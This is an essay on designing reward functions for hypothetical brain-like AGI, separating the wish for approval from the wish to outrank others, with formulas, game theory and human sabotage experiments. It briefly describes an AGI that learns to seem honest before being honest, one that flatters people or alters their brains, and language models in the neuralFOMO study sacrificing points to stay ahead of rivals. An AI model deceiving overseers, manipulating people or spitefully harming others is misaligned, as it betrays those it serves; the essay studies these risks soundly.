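# Approval-seeking without rank-seeking in brain-like AGI

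## Brain-like AGI and the choice of its drives

People want others to think well of them, and many also want to rank above others. The two wishes often occur together, and the word "status" covers both, but a person can have one without the other. Suppose two pupils want praise from the same teacher. Anna is happy when the teacher praises her essay, even if the teacher goes on to praise everyone else's. Ben is happy only if he gets the most praise. If the teacher praises the whole class equally, only Anna gets what she wanted. If the teacher is harsh about every essay but least harsh about Ben's, only Ben gets some of what he wanted.

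Anna has the approval motive, which is the wish that others think well of oneself, whatever they think of anyone else. Ben has the rank motive, which is the wish to stand above others, so that another's loss of standing counts as one's own gain. A teacher could satisfy a whole class of pupils like Anna but could not satisfy two like Ben, because only one pupil can come first. Ben's contest is zero-sum, meaning that one party's gain always comes with matching losses for others.

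On most days nobody could tell the two pupils apart, because both work hard and are delighted when the teacher praises them. They react differently only when the praise given to someone else changes, so how eagerly a person seeks praise does not by itself show which motive they have.

Real children are harder to classify than Anna and Ben. Brummelman, Grapsas and Wiers (2025), in *Praise Addiction in Children*, studied 221 children aged 7 to 13 at a Dutch science museum. Parents rated how heavily their child relied on praise, and the children answered a questionnaire on narcissism, defined as feelings of superiority, a sense of entitlement and a craving for respect and admiration. The children then pressed a button to earn praise, and the number of presses required doubled each time, from two for the second instance of praise to 2,048 for the twelfth. Children whose parents rated them as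 more reliant on praise worked harder for it. Children higher in narcissism reported stronger cravings for praise but did not work harder, and they did not share the low self-esteem of the praise-reliant children. Relying heavily on praise and feeling superior are therefore different traits. The study still does not separate Annas from Bens, because the narcissism scale mixes superiority with a craving for admiration and the button task involved no rival whose praise could rise or fall.

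### A learning system and a steering system

One line of AI safety research takes the human brain as its model, and it matters to that research whether anyone can separate the desire for approval from the desire for rank. Its main author is Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that could do the full range of things people do, including long projects such as founding a company and running it for years without help. Brain-like AGI is hypothetical AGI that learns and chooses by the same kind of algorithms as the human brain, with a reward function (a rule for scoring events as good or bad) that its programmers write.

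*Two subsystems*, a post in Byrnes's series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch, meaning that its output is random garbage early in life and becomes useful only through experience. Byrnes estimates that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem. The rest, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, where genes encode specific instructions more or less directly. Some of these instructions are reflexes, such as getting goosebumps when cold. Others control the training signals sent to the Learning Subsystem, the most important of which is reward.

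Byrnes uses this division of labour to explain why a squirrel grows up to do squirrel things. He argues that squirrel and human cortexes run vaguely similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem sends up a reward for burying nuts in the fall. His matching example for humans is a reward for high social status, which he notes is an oversimplification. Similarly, in machine learning, the same algorithm will become good at chess or Go depending on which game supplies the reward.

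The steering system has no direct access to what the learning system has learned, only crude senses of its own. In a mouse, for instance, a built-in circuit detects an expanding dark blob overhead, which often means a bird, and makes the mouse run. But each brain forms concepts such as grades, debt and popularity during life, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. Genes therefore cannot directly specify a desire for the teacher's praise. Some indirect mechanism has to connect simple built-in signals with the learned idea of a pleased teacher, and Byrnes has proposed a circuit that would do this. A built-in desire to outrank one's classmates would also need such a mechanism, probably a more elaborate one, because it would have to register at least two people's standing and compare them.

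This theory comes from one research programme, and a sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls it "far from validated in its details". The essay cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that evolution put its detailed instructions there, but it is not evidence for any particular social drive. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes lists most evolutionary psychologists as opponents of the theory, naming Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker. They hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind, and would deny that the cortex starts out blank. If they are right, a wish for rank could be innate to the cortex, and a search of the hypothalamus might miss it.

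No one has built a brain-like AGI. Byrnes expects a superintelligent one in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take more or less time. He also expects that large language models will not lead to general intelligence. According to the Asterisk essay, if language models turn out to be enough to reach general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

### What programmers can choose and what they can only influence

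A reward function is the part of a learning system that scores what is happening as good or bad, and so trains what the system comes to want. When a child touches a hot stove, the score is bad, and the child avoids stoves from then on. An innate drive is a part of the brain's reward function that the genes build in. For example, the reward function scores eating when hungry as good without any learning. A learned desire is a want that a person acquires during life because it led to reward or became associated with it. Wanting to get out of debt is a learned desire, since no gene refers to debt, but people usually develop it after a few years of unpaid bills.

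Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a motive is innate or learned. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes notes that people avoid playing with loaded guns because they have learned what guns do, and avoid playing with large harmless spiders because of an innate drive that reassurance never quite removes. They keep back from cliff edges for both reasons. Ben's wish to come first could likewise be innate, learned, or both.

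He could have learned it because whoever takes the lead decides what everyone eats and talks about, so each of a person's other desires gives them some reason to want the lead. The lead is also scarce. In Byrnes's toy model of two people together, their shares of it must add up to 100 percent, so two people who each want 60 percent will clash. Byrnes doubts that there is an innate drive to lead, and instead suggests one drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared.

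His case that the drive to feel liked or admired is innate relies partly on an example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. He would be much more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than to hear the same about an obscure government official, even if the official were far better placed to advance his goals. If his wish for approval were purely learned and practical, he should prefer the official's. The argument has some force, but it rests on introspection, and a learned desire can outlast its original use, as when a retired trader still checks share prices every morning.

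Programmers could write any drive they liked into the reward function in a brain-like AGI's source code, including drives that no animal has ever had. One of Byrnes's examples is a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Some drives may not be optional. Byrnes suspects that an AGI would need something like curiosity early in training, or it would never become intelligent at all. He thinks the social instincts are optional, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of them and are perfectly competent. He bases this mostly on knowing a couple of such people, but if even a few people manage without a given drive, general intelligence does not require it.

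Programmers cannot change a learned desire by editing a line of code. Learned desires come from both the reward function and experience, and programmers control only part of the experience. In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes compares programmers to parents, who can shape a child's behaviour at home, but whose child may grow up, move to a distant city and behave however suits them there. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release, so the real world would become part of its training regardless of what its makers wanted.

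The same reward, approval from people one looks up to, can produce opposite desires. *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a person who is somewhat inclined both to read in bed and to walk alone outdoors. Among friends who admire the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, this person will come to see the walks as what they really want and the reading as a lapse. Among bookish friends, the reverse happens. So a programmer who writes approval into the reward function has decided very little about what the AGI will do to get it. Byrnes makes this point about machines in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), where he worries that an AGI that wants a particular person's approval would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest.

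### Prestige and dominance

Psychologists who study social standing mostly use a different pair of terms, dominance and prestige. As Cheng and colleagues (2010) recount, Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished these as two routes to high status, with dominance resting on intimidation and prestige on skill or expertise. People yield to dominance out of fear and grant prestige freely out of admiration. An employee who hates her boss and obeys because the boss could fire her is yielding to dominance, while a fan who queues for a singer's autograph is granting prestige. Cheng and colleagues (2013) found that both routes raised people's status in groups, although those who used dominance were not well liked. Some theorists accept only one route. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) reviews conflict accounts, in which status comes from the power to make others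 worse off and does not depend on how much they value the person.

Prestige and dominance are ways of standing high in a group, whereas the approval and rank motives are about what a person wants. Ben could go after first place by writing the best essay or by frightening his competitors. Anna could gain a good deal of prestige while caring nothing about who stands where. Approval is also broader than prestige. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) separate status, which is being respected and admired, from inclusion, which is being liked and accepted. A pupil whom everyone likes but nobody looks up to has plenty of inclusion and little status, and Anna might be quite content with that. Dominance is very different from approval, but it does not imply the rank motive either. A father who makes his daughter obey by threatening to take away her bicycle may only want to keep her off the main road.

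### The design question

Byrnes proposes using human social instincts as the starting point for an AGI's reward function. He reasons that humans also have a reward function, and some of them become compassionate, helpful and respectful of norms, so the parts of the human reward function that lead to these traits are worth studying and perhaps adapting. He does not want to copy all of it, and writes in the *Notes* that "we probably don't want AGIs that have teenage angst, bloodlust, status-seeking, etc."

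What he calls Approval Reward is high on the list of things to adapt. A person gets this reward when someone who matters to them seems to feel good while thinking about them. He thinks it is the root of pride in being honest and helpful. In his example, an AGI that cared only about how much pleasure people felt might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He hopes that kind of pride would prevent this.

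In *Social drives 2* Byrnes also says that Approval Reward makes people want to be liked and admired, and that this recognisably leads to status-seeking, or more exactly prestige-seeking. This is a problem for a designer who wants to keep Approval Reward but leave out status-seeking, because the drive seems to produce the behaviour. The conflict eases if "status-seeking" covers two things, Anna's wish to be admired and Ben's wish to be admired more than anyone else. Byrnes does not make quite this distinction, although he does say that the drive to feel liked or admired is closely related to the pursuit of prestige and status but not the same as it.

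Separating approval-seeking from rank-seeking would not remove every danger he has in mind. An AGI built like Anna could still flatter people, or alter their brains so that they adored it, without any interest in rank. But it would lack Ben's incentive to want other people disgraced. This would not be enough to make it safe, but it could matter a great deal in a world with many AGIs and many people for them to be compared with.

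One open question is whether the two motives have separate machinery in people, or whether Ben's wish is just what Anna's turns into in a world of prizes and promotions. Another is whether programmers could separate them in a machine and keep them separate. Byrnes believes that human social instincts are at least partly modular. For example, he thinks the circuit behind compassion for friends is separable from the one behind schadenfreude, so a designer could turn down schadenfreude, perhaps to zero, though with some side effects. He also warns that other pairs of kind and unkind drives may be impossible to separate.

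Knowing whether approval-seeking and rank-seeking are separate in humans would not settle whether they can be separated in an AGI. If they have separate circuits in the human brain, a programmer could copy the one for approval and omit the one for rank, but the AGI might still learn to want rank if it worked in settings where high rank brought advantages. If they share a circuit in humans, a programmer might still be able to write a reward for approval that never compares one person with another, because a programmer, unlike evolution, does not have to build on existing brains.

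## Absolute, relative and rank-based rewards

Rewards for approval are easy to write down, whether or not they compare one person with another. In a group of n agents, who could be pupils, colleagues or AIs, let aᵢ be the approval that agent i receives. A single number leaves out a lot, including whose approval it is, but it is enough to show where the approval motive and the rank motive differ.

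The absolute reward is the agent's own approval and nothing else:

absolute reward of i = aᵢ

Anna's reward has this form, with no term for her classmates. The relative reward takes away some share of what the others receive:

relative reward of i = aᵢ − λ × (average approval of the other n − 1 agents)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much other people's approval hurts. At λ = 0 the relative reward is the same as the absolute one, and at λ = 1 the agent cares only about the gap between itself and the average of the rest. The rank reward ignores amounts and counts places:

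rank reward of i = the number of agents whose approval is lower than aᵢ

Ben's wish to come first is closest to the rank reward. The relative reward (with λ above 0) and the rank reward are both versions of the rank motive, but under the rank reward an agent benefits from another agent's loss only if that loss changes the ranking.

The sum of a group's rewards shows how far its members can all do well at once. With absolute rewards, the sum is the group's total approval, which can keep growing. With relative rewards, each agent's approval aᵢ raises that agent's reward by aᵢ and lowers the reward of each of the n − 1 others by λaᵢ/(n − 1), a total reduction of λaᵢ. The sum is therefore (1 − λ) times the group's total approval. At λ = 1 it is always zero, however much the teacher praises everybody.

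Under rank rewards with no ties, each pair of agents adds exactly one point to the total, because one member of the pair outranks the other. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the total is 3 points for three agents and 435 for a class of thirty. Because this total is fixed, one agent can gain a place only if another loses one. A tied pair adds nothing, so if a teacher approved of all thirty pupils equally, the total would be zero.

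OpenAI used the relative reward with λ = 1 when it trained a system to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five heroes. The system earned rewards for things like collecting gold, which both teams can do at the same time. As *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, only one team can win, so the programmers subtracted the average of the enemies' rewards from each hero's reward. They also added a setting called team spirit, which blended each hero's reward with the average for its own team.

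### A worked example

Suppose agents A, B and C have approval of 6, 5 and 4. B can do something that helps everyone gain 2, which would leave them at 8, 7 and 6. Or B can spread a story about A that lowers A's approval by 3 and costs B 0.5, which would leave them at 3, 4.5 and 4. Compared with doing nothing, B's reward changes as follows:

| Type of reward | B helps everyone | B sabotages A |
|---|---|---|
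| Absolute | +2 | −0.5 |
| Relative | 2 − 2λ | −0.5 + 1.5λ |
| Rank | 0 | +1 |

The relative figures are calculated from the average of A and C, which starts at 5, rises to 7 if B helps, and falls to 3.5 if B sabotages A. B's relative reward therefore starts at 5 − 5λ and becomes 7 − 7λ if B helps or 4.5 − 3.5λ if B sabotages A. Sabotage is better than doing nothing when 1.5λ is more than 0.5, or when λ is above 1/3.

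Helping is still better than sabotage until λ passes 5/7. If λ is 0.5, for example, B will help everyone when it can and sabotage A only when it can't help. An observer who saw B only when it could help would have no reason to suspect it of rivalry.

With the rank reward, B gains nothing by helping, because the order stays the same. Sabotage moves B from second to first. B would even accept a loss of nearly 1 to do this, since it would still finish just above C. But if telling the story could lower A by only 1, B would stay in second place and have no reason to tell it.

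The size of the group matters too. In a group of 31, taking 3 from one rival lowers the average of the others by only 0.1, so the same sabotage would increase the saboteur's reward only if λ were above 5. The rank reward isn't diluted this way, because overtaking one rival gains one place in a group of any size.

### Disliking being behind and enjoying being ahead

The relative reward treats being behind and being ahead as two ends of one scale. People may feel differently about them, and a well-known formula from economics gives each its own weight. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed this utility function for a person i who receives a payoff xᵢ:

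Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ × [1/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × [1/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Each sum runs over all other people j. The term with α (alpha) adds up how far others are ahead of i, and the term with β (beta) adds up how far i is ahead of them. Fehr and Schmidt wrote about money, but x could also be approval. They assumed that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α, so that people dislike inequality in both directions but mind it more when they are behind.

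If β is negative, being ahead raises a person's utility. Suppose one person has 7 and another has 5. With β = 0.5 the first person's utility is 7 − 1 = 6, and with β = −0.5 it is 7 + 1 = 8. Fehr and Schmidt wrote that people who enjoy being ahead "clearly exist", but left negative values out of their main model because these people would have almost no effect on the outcomes of the games they were studying. They added that someone who enjoyed being ahead strongly enough could change the outcomes, because a free rider of that kind would pay to punish the people who cooperated.

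The relative reward is a special case of this function. If α = k and β = −k, the two comparison terms combine, and dividing through by 1 + k gives the relative reward with λ = k/(1 + k). The threshold of 1/3 in the worked example corresponds to k = 1/2. λ approaches 1 only as k grows without limit, and in that limit the agent cares about its own approval only as part of the gap.

Separate weights also show that B's sabotage has more than one possible explanation. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, sabotaging A changes B's utility by −0.5 + (α − β)/2, which is positive whenever α − β is more than 1. If α = 2 and β = 0.5, B dislikes being ahead but still sabotages A because it dislikes being behind much more. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that, in a two-person game, someone who is behind and has α = 4 would give up a dollar to cost the other person $1.25.

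The leader's behaviour distinguishes the two. Suppose A, with 6, could give up 0.5 to lower C from 4 to 1. Nobody is ahead of A, so α has no effect and A's utility changes by −0.5 − β. A gains only if β is below −0.5, which means that it enjoys being ahead. An agent with the rank reward would not do this, because it already outranks both of the others and a wider lead would not increase its reward.

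Machine-learning researchers have used the function as a reward. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) describes agents whose reward was their own payoff minus the two inequality terms, and reports that they cooperated more as a result. Reversing the sign of β in such code, a one-character change, would give the agents extra reward for being ahead.

### Positional goods

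An agent with α above 0 and β = 0 minds being behind and gets nothing from being ahead. A group of such agents could all be content, because nobody is behind if they all have equal approval. In a group of agents with β below 0, each one would want to be ahead of the others. A group can therefore satisfy a wish not to be looked down on much more easily than a wish to look down on others.

Economists and philosophers call goods that are scarce in this way positional goods, an idea that goes back to the economist Fred Hirsch. A good is positional when its value to its owner depends on how much of it other people have. Freiman's *Priority and Position* takes a strict definition from Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, under which the only way to make the smaller shares worth more is to cut the larger ones.

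Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, distinguishes two kinds of positional goods. Position-sensitive goods depend on rank only because of how the world happens to be arranged. A degree helps more in the job market when fewer people have one, but this would matter less if there were more good jobs, or if employers stopped preferring applicants with more education than the work requires. Position-defined goods consist in holding a certain position, such as first place in a race. Giving every runner a gold medal would not produce more winners, because the medal would no longer show who was fastest.

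Praise from a teacher is position-sensitive if the school uses it to award a single scholarship. Anna would then have a reason to care how much praise her classmates got, but the school could remove that reason by funding more scholarships or awarding them on some other basis. Neither change would help Ben, because his goal is position-defined. For pupils like him, a school could at most set up more contests, so that one comes first in chess and another in swimming, and this works only if each is content to be first in something.

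Some goods depend on a person's position relative to others but are not scarce. Cass's main example is the status of equal citizen, which a person can have only in relation to other people but which everyone can have at once. So a reward can involve comparison without making people compete. The problem comes from rewarding an agent for being above others.

### Zero-sum preferences and zero-sum situations

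Agents with purely absolute rewards can still end up in fierce contests. Suppose a judge announces that one of A, B and C will receive 3 extra units of approval. This makes the situation zero-sum, even though none of their rewards depends on anyone else's. If sabotaging A lowers B's reward by 0.5, it is worthwhile whenever it raises B's chance of winning by more than one in six. If the judge cancels the prize, B no longer has a reason to harm A. But if B had a relative reward with λ = 1, it would keep sabotaging A even without a prize, because B's preference is zero-sum in every situation.

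Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, make the same distinction in game theory. Players who care about relative payoffs compare themselves with each other by definition, but players of an ordinary zero-sum game need not. For example, two poker players may each want the money in the pot without caring who is richer.

A zero-sum preference can also make everyone do badly in a situation where everyone could do well. In one game from Duersch and colleagues, two players each choose left or right. If both choose left, each gets 4, and if both choose right, each gets 0. If they choose differently, the one who chose right gets 2 and the other gets 1. A player with an absolute reward should always choose left, since 4 is better than 2 and 1 is better than 0. A player who cares only about the difference should always choose right, since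 that puts the player 1 point ahead instead of level if the opponent chooses left, and level instead of 1 point behind if the opponent chooses right. Two such players therefore both choose right and get 0.

They do not need to be so extreme for this to happen. With the relative reward, when λ is above 2/3, right is the better choice whatever the opponent does. When λ is between 1/2 and 2/3, each player does best by matching the other, so they could end up with 4 each or with nothing. When λ is below 1/2, left is always better.

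Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that any two-person game becomes zero-sum if the players care only about the difference between their payoffs. They distinguish this change in what people want from a change in how people choose. Someone who believes the world is zero-sum may care only about their own payoff but play every game as if the other player's gain had to be their loss. One rule suited to zero-sum games is maximin, which means picking the option whose worst possible result is the least bad.

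This matters for anyone trying to infer motives from behaviour. A pupil like Anna might wrongly believe that the teacher has a fixed amount of praise to give, and so resent her classmates just as Ben does. Her resentment should end once she is shown that the teacher has no such limit, while Ben's would continue. But poor results alone may not correct the habit of assuming a fixed total. Hargreaves Heap and Seven found positive-sum games, in which both players can gain together, where two players using maximin do better than two using the standard equilibrium strategies.

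### The costly-sabotage test

To tell the motives apart, an observer can offer the agent a chance to give up some of its own approval solely to lower a rival's, in a situation that is not zero-sum. An agent with an absolute reward would refuse, however small the loss, while one with a relative or rank reward might accept. The test would be weaker if the agent lost nothing by harming the rival, since an agent with an absolute reward would then be indifferent and might choose the harmful option by accident.

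Varying how much an agent must give up to take from a rival gives a rough measure of the motive. With three agents, taking d from one rival is worth λd/2 to an agent with the relative reward, so λ can be calculated from the most it will give up. If B would give up at most 0.3 to take 3 from A, its λ is 0.2. An observer who tested only 0.5 would have seen B refuse and wrongly concluded that B did not care. Real agents also have other motives, and compassion for A could make B seem much less rivalrous than it is.

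Biologists would call this behaviour spite. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) builds on a model by J. Morgan and K. Steiglitz, who follow the biologist W. D. Hamilton in defining spite as willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. An agent with the relative reward and λ = 1, facing a single rival, meets this definition exactly, because its reward rises whenever the rival loses more than it does. Morgan and Steiglitz's "degree of spite" is a weight between 0 and 1 that plays the same role as λ when there are two agents.

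The word "spite" can also cover motives that have nothing to do with rank. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. Their definition includes revenge. Someone who accepts a loss to hurt a person who cheated them may not care which of the two ranks higher, and may even be acting sensibly if the punishment deters future cheating. Macé and colleagues want AIs to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and they note that researchers still need good ways to distinguish this from spite.

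The test is therefore convincing only if the rival has done nothing to provoke the agent, the agent understands that it will lose approval by acting, and no prize, future advantage or reputation for toughness depends on the result. Testing agents who are already ahead also helps, since an agent who is behind may only want to catch up.

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) offered eight language models choices of this kind. In one, a model could take 5 points and give another model 7, or take 4 and give 2. GPT-5-mini chose the second option, which left it with 1 point fewer and the other model with 5 fewer, and its stated reason was that this kept it ahead. Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to reduce an opponent's score, while Grok-3-Mini prioritized its own points.

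These choices look like rank-seeking, but the experiment does not meet the requirements for showing it. The instructions presented the task as a 100-point evaluation, and in later turns the researchers told each model whether it was ahead or behind. A model could reasonably have concluded that it was in a contest that the higher score would win. Qwen-3-30B made its sacrifice after seeing its opponent move aggressively, so it may have been retaliating. To rule out both explanations, the researchers would have to tell the models that nobody would compare their scores, and pair each model with a peer that had not yet made a move.

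## What people choose when approval and rank conflict

Economists have offered people choices like this since the 1990s. In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked 257 faculty, students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between pairs of imaginary worlds. In one pair, they could earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both worlds. About half chose the first world, giving up half their potential income to earn more than others.

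Other pairs concerned goods like education, intelligence, attractiveness, holidays and praise from a supervisor. The preference for being ahead was strongest for attractiveness and praise, and weakest for holidays. At first sight, this suggests that many people want praise the way Ben does.

But Anna might choose the world with less praise too. She wants her teacher to think well of her, and the number of compliments she gets is a poor measure of that. She can infer that a teacher who praises her twice a year and never praises anyone else thinks highly of her, but she may suspect the opposite of one who praises her five times and everyone else ten times. Praise from a supervisor can also lead to promotion, so its value depends on how much praise colleagues get. A cleaner question would describe the supervisor's opinions instead of remarks. People could choose between a supervisor who thinks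 very highly of everyone and one who thinks fairly well of them and badly of all their colleagues.

The answers also cost the respondents nothing, and people may choose differently when they have to pay.

### Paying to pull others down

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, ran a game with real money. Their main sample was 116 people at Warwick University, mostly students, in groups of four. Each group began with ten rounds of betting. The experimenters picked two players in each group by alphabetical order of surname and gave them 130 units to bet in each round, while the other two got 100. The favoured pair later received a gift of 500 units. Everyone could see these advantages on screen. After the betting and the gift, the favoured players had about £11 each and the others about £6. Each player then decided anonymously how much of the others'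 money to destroy, paying between 2 and 25 pence for each pound destroyed, though nobody could gain any money this way.

Even so, 62.5 percent of the players chose to pay to destroy other players' money, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings this way. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25 pence to deter nearly everyone. At that price, players destroyed less money, but just as many destroyed some.

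The relative reward does not easily explain this. In a group of four, destroying £1 of one player's money lowers the average of the other three by 33 pence. A player with the relative reward would pay 2 pence to do this if λ were above 0.06, but would pay 25 pence only if λ were above 0.75. If λ varied from person to person, fewer people should have destroyed money at the higher price. Zizzo and Oswald thought no existing model could explain the absence of this effect.

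Most of those who destroyed money took the most from the richest player, as someone in last place would have to do whether they wanted to come first or wanted everyone to end up equal. The poorer players also targeted gifts much more than money won by betting, which is better evidence of their motive. Ben would not care how a rival got a pound, since it puts the rival ahead either way. Zizzo and Oswald concluded that the poorer players cared more about whether the advantage was deserved than about relative position.

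The richer players destroyed money too, though unfairness explains their choices less well. One wrote afterwards that the others were obviously going to "fry" him, so he did it to them first. All the decisions took effect together, so this could not have saved any of his money, but it could have stopped him from ending up far below everyone else. About 15 percent of the richer players who destroyed money destroyed at least as much of the poorer pair's as of the other rich player's. Of all the players, they are the most likely to have enjoyed being ahead, but they may have been taking revenge in advance.

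Zizzo dealt with this problem in a follow-up, *Fear the evil eye*, in which all the players made a decision but only one decision, drawn at random, took effect. The player whose decision counted therefore could not be attacked. Almost half of the players still paid to destroy money, and they eliminated about 23 percent of the others' earnings. Expecting an attack may explain some of the destruction in the original game, but probably not most of it.

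Other experimenters removed the unfairness as well. *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2013) describes a game by Abbink and Sadrieh in which two players could destroy each other's money but had no conventional reason to. Up to 40 percent of them did, more often when they could hide it. A wish to be thought well of may have kept some of the others from acting on an urge to harm, but they may also simply have feared retaliation.

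Charness and his colleagues wanted to know whether people would sabotage each other for rank alone. They recruited 585 students in Rennes and Lyon, who worked in groups of three on a dull task, turning numbers into letters for ten two-minute periods. The groups changed every period. Everyone earned the same fixed wage of about one euro per period and could read a magazine instead of working. Students who never saw how the others had done averaged 23 correct answers per period. Those who saw their rank averaged almost 29, although the extra work earned them no more money.

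Students could then pay 5 cents per point to reduce the scores of the other two in some sessions, or to inflate their own score in others. Some groups also saw a gold medal on screen for the top scorer and a donkey hat for the bottom one.

| What students could buy | Bought in an average period | Bought at least once in ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, without medals | 7% | 35% |
| Sabotage, with medals | 14% | 51% |
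| A higher score of their own, without medals | 15% | 35% |
| A higher score of their own, with medals | 15% | 41% |

The saboteurs mostly targeted whoever ranked immediately above them or was tied with them. This fits the rank reward from the previous section better than the relative reward, under which taking a point from either rival would be worth the same. Revenge also played a part, since students who lost points to sabotage in one period sabotaged more in the next, even though they were in a different group by then.

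These results are probably the best evidence here that some people want rank for its own sake, but the ranks were not private. At the start of each period, students could see how often each member of their new group had finished first and last, or how many medals and donkey hats each had collected. Charness and colleagues made these records public on purpose, because they thought that image and status require publicity. A student like Anna, who just wanted these strangers to think well of her, would have had a reason to sabotage someone, since they judged her partly by her past ranks. If the experimenters had shown each rank only to the student who held it, sabotage could not have improved anyone's opinion of the saboteur.

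The stakes were also tiny. In the sessions without medals, a student who bought sabotage in a given period spent about 20 cents on it. Charness and colleagues suggest that people would sabotage more if the stakes were higher, but outside the laboratory sabotage usually costs more too, and people can get caught.

When all three members of a group came from the same school, students sabotaged each other less but inflated their own scores more. They seem to have cared at least as much about beating their schoolmates, but were less willing to hurt them to do it. Measuring only sabotage would have underestimated how competitive they were.

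### Measuring the motives with questionnaires

Half or more of the students who could sabotage others never did, even though sabotage was cheap and anonymous. Perhaps they lacked a motive that the saboteurs had. Psychologists study such differences mostly with questionnaires, and one line of research is about what makes people feel good about themselves.

According to sociometer theory, which Mark Leary and colleagues put forward in 1995, self-esteem is a gauge of social acceptance. It drops when other people reject someone, which prompts the person to repair the relationship. In their hierometer theory, Mahadevan and colleagues proposed that a person's self-regard also tracks their place in the hierarchy and adjusts how ready they are to compete for a higher one.

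They tested the two theories on both self-esteem and narcissism. In their first survey, 940 adults rated their own status (how far others respected them) and inclusion (how far others liked them). Because the two ratings tend to rise together, the researchers held one constant when calculating the other's correlation with self-esteem and narcissism. Self-esteem correlated 0.30 with status and 0.31 with inclusion, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Narcissism correlated 0.31 with status and only 0.01 with inclusion. In a second survey of 627 people, narcissism was again higher in people who reported more status, but lower in those who reported more inclusion. Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues (2016) had earlier found consistent support for the hierometer theory and mixed support for the sociometer theory.

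Surveys like these cannot show which came first, because feeling respected may raise self-esteem, or confident people may assume that others respect them. The researchers therefore gave 259 students a fake personality test and randomly told each one that they had high or low potential for status and, separately, high or low potential for inclusion. Students who got good news about status rated their self-esteem at 5.9 out of 8 on average, compared with 4.2 for those who got bad news. Good news about inclusion also raised self-esteem, from 4.4 to 5.5. Students rated themselves as slightly more narcissistic after good news about status and slightly less narcissistic after good news about inclusion.

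People therefore respond differently to respect and to liking. But Anna and Ben, either of whom could want respect, liking or both, differ over whether it matters how much other people get. The experiment could not show whether this mattered to the students, because both kinds of feedback were comparative. Students given good news about inclusion read that they had scored around the 91st percentile and were much more likely than their peers to be liked. No students read that people would like them a great deal and like everyone else just as much.

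Three statements in the surveys came closer to the approval motive. Respondents rated how far other people approved of their way of life, approved of their behaviour and thought well of their conduct. Their answers correlated with each other but did not fit with the rest of either the status scale or the inclusion scale, so Mahadevan and colleagues dropped all three statements. This hints that being thought well of for one's conduct is different from both being admired and being liked. The evidence is weak, though, because the statements have similar wording and people tend to answer similar questions alike.

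A different questionnaire measures the rank motive more directly. *Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry* (Back, Küfner and colleagues, 2013) divides narcissism into two parts. People high in admiration promote themselves and agree with statements such as "I deserve to be seen as a great personality". People high in rivalry put others down and agree with statements such as "I want my rivals to fail" and "I enjoy it when another person is inferior to me". Ben might well agree with the rivalry statements, but Anna would have no reason to.

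Among 953 German-speaking internet users, the correlation between admiration and rivalry was 0.43. The correlation between admiration and the three statements about wanting rivals to fail or be inferior was 0.35, so differences in how strongly people seek admiration account for only about 12 percent of the differences in how much they want others beneath them. Both scores were fairly stable over five weeks. *An Italian Validation of the Narcissism Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire (NARQ)* replicated the findings. *New study identifies two factors* (Schepke, 2023) describes research in which people high in admiration felt they had more status and inclusion, while rivalry was indirectly linked to lower self-esteem.

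Many people want admiration, then, without much wanting their rivals to fail. But the admiration scale doesn't measure Anna's motive either, because it covers wanting to be special, and not everyone can be special. The rivalry scale is also imperfect, because it relies on people admitting to unattractive feelings. When Back and colleagues had a friend or relative rate each of 96 people, those ratings correlated with the people's self-ratings at 0.51 for admiration but only 0.27 for rivalry. The researchers suggest that rivalry is harder for others to observe and more loaded with judgement.

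Back and colleagues think that both scores reflect one overarching goal rather than two basic motives. In their model, narcissists want to maintain a grandiose view of themselves. They do this by seeking admiration and, when they feel that someone threatens that view, by attacking rivals. If this is right, a person could score high on seeking admiration and low on attacking rivals because they have had a lot of praise and few threats.

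### Whether the desire for status is basic

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed the evidence in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* and concluded that it is. Some psychologists believe instead that people want status only because it helps them to be accepted. For a motive to count as fundamental, the review required that satisfying it affect long-term well-being and health, and that the motive drive a wide range of behaviour, not be a by-product of another motive, and appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

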